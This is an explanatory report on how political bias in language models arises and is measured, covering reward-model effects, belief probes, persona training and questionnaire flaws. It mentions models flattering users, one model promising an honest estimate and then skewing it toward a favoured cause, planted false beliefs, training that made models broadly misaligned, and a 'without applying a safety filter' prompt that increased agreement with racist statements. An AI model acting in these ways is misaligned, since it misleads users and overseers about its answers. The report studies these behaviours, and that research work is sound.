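Finally, this evidence covers one 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024. Tam found the Instruct version neutral on every prompt, but in the study by Osman and colleagues it chose "neutral" for only 11.4 percent of its judgments on politicians' posts. Tam argues that earlier studies found a left lean because their questionnaires forced models to choose, but Osman and colleagues offered a neutral option. The model may be neutral when it can write an overview and much less so when someone asks for its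 stance.

A better test would be to train separate probes on the base and Instruct models with the same tweets, then check whether each probe works on the other model. Recording the probe scores throughout an answer, as Kim and colleagues did, would show whether a balanced reply avoids the partisan direction or moves back and forth along it.

### How post-training can add a lean

Post-training can make a model sound more neutral while giving it a political lean that appears when it has to pick a side. For instance, post-training moved the three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues studied from near the center of the electorate to the position of strong Democrats. The lean may come from the example answers used in post-training, since the political text in OLMo 3's post-training data leaned left more heavily than its pretraining text.

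Another source is the reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Developers usually build it from a language model and train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In theory, the best result under these rules is:

*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)*

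The setting *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Dierking and colleagues use this formula to explain how a small majority among raters can lead a model to give the majority's view almost every time. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write an answer for or against stricter gun laws, and 55 percent of raters prefer the answer in favor. A standard reward model would score that answer about 0.2 higher. With *β* at 10, the trained model would favor stricter laws 88 percent of the time, and with *β* at 20, 98 percent. A model can therefore become one-sided even when no rater is extreme, though real training only approximates this calculation.

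A reward model can have a political lean even when it isn't trained on political judgments. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, then compared their scores for left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. The models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean, and it was stronger in larger models.

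One possible explanation for the lean is that the statements labeled true resemble left-leaning writing in tone or subject. Another is that on some issues, such as climate change, left-leaning statements more often agree with the scientific evidence, in which case removing the lean could make a model less accurate. The second explanation works less well for questions of value, such as how to weigh gun owners' freedom against public safety, which facts alone can't answer.

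The lean could also come from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that the models' values differed depending on their base model. A lean from pretraining could therefore reach an assistant through both its own base model and the reward model that grades it. *Reward Model Perspectives* reports that reward models also match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. Neither finding shows how much of a finished assistant's lean arises this way.

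Developers can change the training goal to protect minority views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for coverage within a single answer. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer specify how often each view should appear across answers, and penalize the model for departing from that target. The ideal result is a compromise between the two distributions:

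*share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α*

The developer has to choose the target split. The setting *α* runs from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the model matches it exactly. If ordinary training would give a 98–2 split on gun laws and the target is 50–50, an *α* of 0.5 gives 87.5–12.5. In two preliminary tests on a small Llama model, the method moved the mix of answers on one pair of values closer to its target while training the model to favor one value in a second pair.

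## The difference between representing a view and endorsing it

A developer who trains a model toward a 50–50 split on gun laws controls how often it argues for each side, but not whether it endorses one. Writing a good essay for a handgun ban only represents that view. Endorsing it should leave four signs:

- The model asserts the view unprompted and without attributing it to anyone.
- It defends the view when a user challenges it.
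- It reasons from the view in other tasks.
- Its internal state marks the view as true.

Suppose a model writes, "The country should ban handguns." It might be quoting a campaign group, playing a campaigner in a scene the user requested, or giving its own advice to a user who asked how to reduce shootings. The table shows what to expect if only the advice is an endorsement.

| Sign | As itself | Quoting a source | In role |
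|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Gives the ban as its own advice | Names the group that wants the ban | Gives the ban as the opinion of a character the user asked for |
| Defense | Keeps recommending the ban after objections | Explains the group's reasons | Defends the ban until the scene ends |
| Reasoning elsewhere | Assumes a ban when it writes a city's safety plan | Writes the plan as it would have anyway | Assumes a ban only in the character's plans |
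| Internal state | Marks the ban as right | Marks as true only that the group wants a ban | Marks as true only that the character wants a ban |

Any one of these signs can mislead a tester. A model playing a role may argue for the ban as persistently as a model that endorses it, so the tester has to end the role-play and ask again.

### Signs in a model's behavior

Agreeing with a user can look like asserting a view. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tests for this by giving a model each of two opposing stances, in the tone of a casual chat with a friend, and counting how often it agrees. On tea and coffee, the model agreed with one stance 100 percent of the time and with its opposite 95 percent of the time, so agreeing with either stance did not reveal a preference. On vegetarianism, it agreed with one stance 85 percent of the time and never with the other.

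A model can cite a source for a claim without asserting the claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the instructions of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the instructions as the source. The researchers then trained it further on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing each fact before the documents that assumed it was true. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the instructions, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses counted as belief rose from 9 percent to 86 percent after training on ten thousand facts.

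A further round of training rewarded the model for not citing the instructions, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes their own measure harder to trust. Tests of neutrality have the same problem, because training a model never to voice an opinion removes the most visible sign of endorsement, whether or not it changes the other three.

How long a model defends a view depends on the strength of the challenge. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterward, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. A model that changes its position after ten rounds may never have held it, or may have held it and responded to good reasons. Changing position when a user asks only "are you sure?" is better evidence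 of weak commitment, because the user has offered no reason.

Geng and colleagues also compared models' stated answers with their actions on 51 political questions, including gun control. Models answered each question and carried out a task in which every option implied a stance, then repeated both after reading long political texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0 percent of its stated answers and 25.6 percent of its actions, so a test that asked only for opinions would have missed the larger change.

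A model can reason from a value that it never states. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and a bad cause would receive it otherwise. A second version reversed the rule. Most models shifted their estimates somewhat in the direction that favored the good cause. In one run, the good cause would receive the money only if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 promised an honest answer and calculated 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million.

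The same design would also work for political views, with a gun-rights group and a gun-control group as the two causes. Betley and colleagues instead tested moral causes, loyalty to the model's developer and leisure activities. In most of their tasks, the only evidence that a model holds a value is the bias that the value is supposed to explain. The results are therefore better evidence of a consistent bias than of its cause.

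### Decoding what a character believes

Researchers have to examine the network to check the internal sign, and they can easily find a view there and wrongly conclude that the model holds it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) decoded two conflicting beliefs about the same event from one model, Mistral 7B Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other.

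After each story, the researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." The statement has two labels, one for whether Noor would believe it and one for whether it is true in the story. If Noor missed the swap, she would believe the statement, but an all-knowing observer would not. The researchers trained linear probes to predict each label from the activations of each attention head. Probes could predict the observer's view from many heads. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting the character's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. A probe could identify both views at once from some heads.

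A successful probe shows that a simple formula can read some information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Zhu and colleagues tested whether it does by shifting the activations along the probes' directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed. When the character was mistaken, Mistral normally got 33 percent of the questions right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two options. Shifting toward "true for the character, false for the observer" raised the figure to 66 percent. Shifting in a random direction left it at 33 percent, and shifting along the direction for the character's belief alone gave 30 percent.

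The shift also lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent when the character was right, so part of the gain may come from a general push toward answers that contradict the facts. But the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 percent, and it could not have improved that much without telling the versions apart. The experiment is good evidence that some of the decoded information affects the model's answers.

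The result from Zhu and colleagues is weaker evidence about the model's own beliefs. They treat the observer's view as the model's, but the label records only what is true in the story, and a model can track that without believing that the story's characters exist. A political debate has no narrator to settle who is right. A probe might show from a transcript that a hunter opposes a ban and a campaigner supports it, without revealing the model's own position. The political direction that Kim and colleagues found has the same limitation.

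### Measuring the depth of a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in models and measured "belief depth", which they defined as whether a model applies a fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. To test the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had the model write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, and debate a second model that pointed out contradictions.

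The internal test used truth probes, which are linear probes trained on statements known to be true or false and then used to score new ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested such probes on simple, unambiguous statements and found that larger models represent truth more abstractly, in a way that applies across topics. It also raised the concern that probes may detect features that only correlate with truth in their training data.

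When Slocum and colleagues supplied a false fact in a convincing prompt, the model used it in code and estimates but often abandoned it in debate, even though the standard truth probe, which reads the model's internal state, classified most of these facts as true. Models trained on tens of thousands of invented documents kept the false claims under most challenges, unless the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

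A stricter probe could still distinguish most of the planted facts from real ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected a difference in wording rather than disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon and colleagues applied similar tests to role-play, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B and repeating some experiments on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from particular eras. For each one, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Both sets are false, so a general tendency to rate falsehoods more highly can't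 explain a difference in their ratings.

The researchers created the personas in four ways. They described the character in the model's instructions, put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, or trained the model on 300 example answers in character. The fourth and deepest method, character training, started with a written account of the character's voice and worldview and ended by training the model on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on bad medical advice, which made those models broadly misaligned, much as insecure code did in the experiments Marks and colleagues describe.

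The researchers scored each claim with a truth probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, using a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also ran two tests of behavior. In the defense test, they presented a claim as the model's own earlier statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the generalization test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. A judge model graded the answers.

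| Training | Rise in truth score, Llama | Defends claim, Llama | Reasons from claim, Llama | Rise in truth score, Qwen | Defends claim, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% | 0.04 | 17% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% | 0.09 | 42% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% | 0.15 | 43% |

Example answers were enough to make Llama identify as the character 98 percent of the time. But they raised the truth score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim but kept speaking as the character. Prompting alone also had little effect on its internal scores.

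The persona's outlook still had some effect. After training on example answers, Llama defended 14 percent of the claims the persona would have believed but only 0.5 percent of those the persona would have rejected. After character training, the figures were 62 and 13.5 percent. Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others, because the misaligned models were tested on different claims. The rise of 0.28 is an average over denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people who committed them, the two kinds of falsehood whose scores rose most. The 56 percent covers 390 statements from 13 categories, including neutral ones whose truth scores barely moved. There is good evidence that misalignment training changed the model more deeply, but the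 exact ratio of 0.28 to 0.05 means little.

Llama defended claims slightly more often after character training than after misalignment training, though its truth scores rose less than half as much. Within the persona models, a claim's truth score helped predict whether the model would defend it. The defense rate rose from about 7 percent for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27 percent for claims one standard deviation above it. The relationship was too weak for either measure to substitute for the other.

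Training can also rotate the direction along which a model represents truth, so a probe trained on the original model may misread the new one. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each model whose weights they changed. With the new probes, character training lowered the scores of truths that the persona's era rejected, but the original probe did not confirm this.

### Internal readings that follow the role

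Prompting can change truth readings far more than it did for the historical personas. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes-or-no questions with factual answers and applied it to Google's Gemma 3 27B. They replayed conversations that gave the model a role to play. In one conversation, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and then called itself a god. Afterward, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

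In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the truth probe's reading switched sides as the speaker changed. If the same thing happens in a debate about gun laws, a probe applied mid-debate would favor the current speaker's position. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the switching as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes.

Differences in method may explain the two studies' results. Sturgeon and colleagues averaged over many claims per persona, half of which were general knowledge of the era, while Lampinen and colleagues asked about the exact topic of a conversation several turns long. Lampinen and colleagues also found that science-fiction stories in the prompt changed the readings much less than conversations did, so the model's participation in the conversation seems to matter. A reading taken while the model is playing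 a role therefore needs to be compared with one from a fresh conversation.

### From facts to values

The main gap in this evidence is that truth probes are trained on factual claims, while political disagreement is largely about values. A truth probe could in principle score a factual claim such as "Background checks reduce gun deaths." But "The right to own a handgun matters more than a small reduction in deaths" is a value judgment, and facts alone can't determine its correct label. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes also work on statements joined by "and" and, less well, by "or", but those statements are still factual. Slocum and colleagues say their work doesn't cover beliefs about values.

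*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use by the model in producing its output. The last three carry over to values fairly easily, but accuracy does not, because there is no agreed answer to check against.

A probe for the values a model endorses would need labels based on the model's own behavior, such as the positions it keeps recommending across many tasks. The probe could therefore be no better than the behavioral tests used to produce those labels. Its training examples would need to include both left-wing and right-wing positions that the model endorses, or it might just learn to recognize left-wing text. It would also have to distinguish endorsing a view from quoting it or arguing for it in a role.

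In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) first asked Qwen 2.5 14B to support or oppose 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and looked for the direction along which its activations varied most. At one middle layer, positions along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the model's ratings and also the arguments it gave when it evaluated controversial statements in its own words.

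But the direction was not specific to values. Its readings correlated at 0.995 with those of a direction derived from true and false statements about alphabetical order. Lu and colleagues conclude that it covers both what is good and what is true, but it may reflect little more than the answer the model is about to give. A model playing a campaigner for a ban has to assent to the ban whether or not it endorses it, so measuring assent would not separate the character's position from the model's own.

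Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to using a model's behavior as the label. They offered models pairs of tasks, recorded which one each model chose to do, and calculated how strongly it favored each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions for Gemma 3 27B correlated at 0.87 with the measured preferences. The researchers also applied the probe to first-person political statements based on OpinionQA, with the model instructed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican.

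On Gilg and colleagues' second model, Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe scored opposite sides higher under the two instructions. On Gemma, it separated the sides strongly under the Democratic instruction and hardly at all under the Republican one. The probe seems to at least partly track the active persona's preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for underlying preferences that stay the same across all the personas and found no clear evidence of them. With no persona, a separate text-analysis model without access to the activations distinguished the political statements about as well as the probe did, so some of the probe's signal may come from the statements' wording.

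Work on moral judgments suggests why a specific probe is hard to build. Liga and Yu studied the attention heads that change a model's answer to a moral question (*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, 2026). In 14 models, those heads mattered about as much for judgments based on other kinds of norms. A probe for political values could easily pick up this general mechanism for evaluation. None of these attempts has yet separated values a model endorses from those it merely expresses.

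### Whether "belief" applies to a model at all

Some researchers reject the word "belief" for language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Shanahan's 2022 argument that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because it only predicts sequences. The role-play account supports a related doubt, since it holds that a base model has no voice of its own.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this objection confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Their reply removes the objection, but they treat the idea as a hypothesis and accept that models may turn out to have no representation that meets their requirements for belief.

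*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues more directly that language models have beliefs, since they seem to know a lot about the world and knowing something involves believing it. The paper also distinguishes belief from other mental states by the standard for its correctness. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. By that test, a model that voices Darwin's views on the aether is doing something closer to imagining.

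Others define belief by behavior. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes an approach similar to that of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that a model's belief shows in consistent answers to direct questions. Consistency is easy to test, but it covers only part of what the four signs measure. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for their probe scores and behavioral results, and do not claim that a model literally has beliefs.

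The argument from knowledge is also less useful in politics. If truth is the standard for belief, that standard applies more clearly to "background checks reduce gun deaths" than to "the country should ban handguns". A model could have beliefs about the effects of gun laws and still hold no position on which laws are right. But if it assumes a handgun ban in every safety plan it writes, its users get one-sided advice whether or not it has beliefs.

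## Tests that make the model agree or disagree

A forced-choice test gives a model a statement and a short list of answers, then records which one it picks. The test captures at most assertion, one of the four signs of endorsement, but it is easy to run and produces a position that can be plotted on a chart. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire that has barely changed since 2001.

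### How the Political Compass produces a position

The test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". The four possible answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test's website converts them into an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

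The scoring formula is secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs it almost exactly from the scores the website returned for 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Switching an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points or the social score by an average of 0.47.

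Suppose every statement has the average weight and a model always answers "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Each economic answer then moves the economic score 0.555 points left or right, and each social answer moves the social score 0.235 points. A model that gives 12 left-wing and 6 right-wing economic answers scores (6 − 12) × 0.555, or about −3.3. If it also gives 30 libertarian and 13 authoritarian social answers, its social score is (13 − 30) × 0.235, or about −4.0. Its overall result is left-libertarian, although it gave the right-wing answer to a third of the economic statements.

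### The usual result

Most chat models score in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. The 24 that Rozado tested averaged −3.69 on the economic axis. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 much further out, at (−8.38, −8.10). *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that placed 96.3 percent of models in this quarter. Barmettler also gave a Swiss voter questionnaire to 66 models, some from as late as March 2026, and they clustered to the left of the average member of parliament.

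The lean also appears without a questionnaire. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) placed eight models on the compass according to the arguments in their open-ended answers. All eight were left-libertarian, and xAI's Grok was the closest to the baseline. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play, seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, leaned right, but not by a statistically significant amount.

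### Wording and format move the score

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made a detailed case against this use of the test. When they asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective", its position moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). A similar rewording moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each move was about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

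The models' answers also depended on the format. When they wrote blog posts or opinion pieces instead of answering multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so with 23. No statement changed in the other direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran almost 2,700 tests on four small models to separate several influences on the scores. Settings such as temperature made little difference, but the phrasing of the question often did. Additional training also shifted the scores, and neutral text did so about as often as political text. They found similar effects on 8 Values, another questionnaire. Reading mathematical formulas does not change people's politics, so Kamal and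 colleagues doubt that such tests are valid for models.

With that many tests, even small shifts can be statistically significant. The content of the training text can also matter a lot. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training on left-leaning economic material moved GPT-4.1 to (−10.00, −9.49), and training on right-leaning material erased or reversed its lean.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, each under 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In chat tests, adding one sentence that told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised their social scores by 0.6 to 3.1 points, as they became more likely to agree with statements such as one about racial superiority.

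### Models that favor one answer

Some models give the same answer to almost every question. OLMo's base version answered "no" all 1,222 times, and in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, its post-trained version answered "no" 1,156 times. Their answers contain almost no information about the policies in the questions.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for such habits in five models using questions about legal texts. GPT-4o chose the second of two options for 1,265 of 3,394 English questions. When Braun turned the choice into a yes-or-no question about the first option, GPT-4o said "no" 2,145 times. Braun also asked the models whether they *disagreed* with the first option, and concluded that they favor the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

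Braun's counts fit a different explanation better. The models seem to have had a habit of rejecting whatever option they were asked about. GPT-4o had originally chosen the first option 2,129 times, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" that many times when asked whether it disagreed. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than they would have if they were consistent.

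On the Political Compass, that habit could look like an ideology. Agreement moves the social score one way on 31 statements and the other way on 12, so a model that strongly disagrees with everything ends up 4.36 points from the center. *Navigating the digital spectrum* describes this score as authoritarian, but its own chat tests suggest it is libertarian, because agreeing more made the models look more authoritarian. The models Röttger and colleagues tested also mostly moved toward the libertarian side when they switched from agreeing to disagreeing. A habit of rejecting statements could therefore explain part of the usual libertarian result.

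### Why a score of zero proves little

A model can score near the center by ignoring the content of the statements, as with the base models' incoherent answers. On the Political Compass, agreement is the right-wing answer to nine economic statements and the left-wing answer to the other nine, so strongly disagreeing with all 18 gives an economic score of 0.0. Random answers average (0, 0), and by the reconstructed formula the standard deviation of a single random run is about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Random guessing could therefore easily produce a score of (1, −1).

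Even if a model reads every statement and gives moderate answers, a score at the center of the test doesn't show that the model is neutral. The center's location depends on which statements the test's creators chose in 2001 and how they weighted them, and public opinion may be somewhere else. Aldahoul and colleagues used a different scale, from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and found the median US voter near 0.30. A model at zero on that scale would be to the left of the median voter.

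### No way to answer "both"

A model that has to agree or disagree cannot show balance. Röttger and colleagues gave models the test's four options without telling them to pick one. No model always picked one, and Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never did. In a sample of 100 answers that did not fit the format, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals. The two-sided answers are the best evidence of balance, but a forced-choice test cannot record them.

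Testers often press a model until it chooses an answer. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used prompts meant to do this. Tracking AI, a website run by the TV producer Maxim Lott, gives chatbots the Political Compass test every day. If a chatbot refuses a question, the site asks it up to ten times. If it still refuses, the site records the refusal but uses the chatbot's most recent answer from an earlier day to calculate its position on the test's map.

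The effect can be large. Suppose 80 percent of a model's answers on gun laws are "it depends", 15 percent support stricter laws and 5 percent oppose them. If forcing a choice preserved the three-to-one ratio, the test would show 75 percent support. Tam doubts the left lean reported in earlier questionnaire studies because of this problem.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models choices between values and included "equal preference" and "depends" as possible answers. When stating their preferences, the models chose one of these two answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Osman and colleagues tested models on politicians' posts, and those models chose "neutral" far less often, so the effect of a neutral option depends on the task.

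Other evidence suggests that forced answers are still informative. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "prefer not to answer" option to tests of social bias, and the split among the remaining answers rarely changed by more than 5 percentage points. Models that often abstained were not reliably less biased when they did answer. If political questions work the same way, a forced-choice test can show which side a model tends to pick when it picks one, but not how often it would pick one if it were allowed to decline.

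### Repairing the questionnaire

One fix is to ask each question in many ways and average the results. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used 11 paraphrases of every Political Compass statement in each of 14 languages. Averaging makes the score depend less on any one wording, but it does not correct for a badly chosen statement.

Faulborn and colleagues therefore also changed the statements. They used political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have relied on for decades, and compared them with the Political Compass. Besides reversing each statement's political meaning, they reworded it, and they asked about every version in ten different ways. A separate model classified the free-text answers. Their score is:

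*lean = (R − L) / 2*

*R* is the share of right-wing statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and *L* is the same for left-wing statements. Suppose a model agrees with 70 percent of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent, so *L* = 0.5. It agrees with 40 percent of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50 percent, so *R* = −0.1. Its lean is (−0.1 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.3, which is left of center. A model that agrees with everything has *L* = *R* = 1 and a lean of zero. A model that is neutral on everything also has a lean of zero, so the formula removes the effect of always agreeing but can't distinguish it from neutrality.

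With the survey items, most of the post-trained models still leaned left and none was clearly on the right. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, especially GPT-3.5, but the two sets of statements ranked about 85 percent of model pairs in the same order on economic questions and about 80 percent on cultural ones. The reversed statements are not always exact opposites. One statement praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament, and its reversal calls for a democratic leader who works closely with parliament. Someone who distrusts leaders in general could reject both.

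Reordering the answers and their labels keeps a model's preference for a position or label from skewing its score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* presents each question in four arrangements, reversing the order of the answers, their labels, both or neither. If a model always picks the first answer, its answers cancel out and it scores (0, 0). A score far from zero is therefore good evidence that the model is responding to the statements, but a score near zero is even harder to interpret.

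The same study therefore measured the share of individual answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction. Answering at random would give 50 percent. The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, reached 71 percent on economic statements and 70 percent on social ones. The smallest, with 1 billion, was at 50 percent on both, and telling it to adopt a political persona made no difference. Its central position shows that it was responding inconsistently to the statements, not that it held centrist views.

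Another repair puts examples in the prompt. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, the prompt gives the model 60 questions with one Swiss politician's answers, and the model predicts that politician's answer to the next question. The researchers repeat this for many politicians. They define bias as the average probability the model gives to "yes" minus the share of politicians who actually said yes. If the model gives "yes" an average probability of 60 percent and half the politicians said yes, the bias is 10 percentage points.

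For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the examples reduced the standard deviation of the bias across 50 paraphrases from 30.1 to 11.5 points. Examples with random answers reduced it to 19.9, so much of the improvement came from showing the model the expected format. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation fell only from 25.2 to 21.7. The method can also create problems. OLMo's 1,222 "no" answers came from this version of the test, but the base model did not always say "no" when the prompt was shorter. A low bias score shows that a model can predict politicians' answers, which is closer to having access to their viewpoints than to having no opinions.

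### What a repaired test can establish

Repaired tests are most useful for comparing models. Barmettler reports that the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variation in scores, and phrasing less than 2 percent, in the work by Sakhawat and colleagues. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), current chatbots answered the same questions every day. For most of them, answers given 25 days apart differed less than answers from different models. A test repeated under the same conditions can therefore show that one model leans further left than another, or that a new version leans differently from the old one.

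Such a test can also show whether a model leans consistently one way across many wordings, but that lean is an average. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer to 46 policy questions as −1 for liberal or 1 for conservative, and the variance within a model averaged 0.60. A model with a variance of 0.60 would give about 82 percent of its answers on one side and 18 percent on the other. Strong partisans among US voters were about as mixed as the models, with an average variance of 0.61.

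A model that leans one way on general statements may not lean the same way on specific policies. Barmettler also asked leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referenda held from 2021 to 2026, using the government's official summaries. The eight models that answered enough of the referenda had generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referenda most of them agreed more with parties of the center and center-right. Grok voted yes only 3 times and Mistral 8 times, and they rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change, but a habit of answering "no" would produce the same votes. Asking the models whether to keep the existing law would help distinguish the two explanations.

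The other six models voted yes about as often as no, so a general habit of voting no is less likely to explain their shift. However, they may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision on 47 of the 48 referenda, and if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced the results would seem to agree with those parties. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with voters on referenda held after a model's release, but some models had only eight such referenda.

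## Tests that grade the model's written answers

People often ask chatbots to write or explain something political, and questionnaires show little about how chatbots handle those requests. Developers and outside researchers therefore also grade longer answers, usually by having a language model, called a judge model, score them. A written answer can present both sides, but its score depends on the judge model's criteria.

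### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic released its automated test in November 2025. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, for instance on Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. It has 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out to one pair per topic for each type. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, reviews of evidence and questions such as "would you support…". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges three things:

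- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get helpful answers of similar depth, with equally strong evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example in a sentence beginning with "however".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

The main score, even-handedness, measures balance between two conversations, so a user who has only one of them may still get a one-sided text. For example, if a model writes equally good essays for and against a handgun ban, the pair is even-handed even if neither essay mentions a counterargument. In the published results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46 percent of its answers.

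Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Anthropic considers the first four about equal. The Claude models ran with a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the lack of one.

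Newer Claude models do well even without those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 percent with no system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, failures fell from about 69 to 23. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user of a position. Refusals also fell, from 5.1 to 2.1 percent, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing fewer requests from one side.

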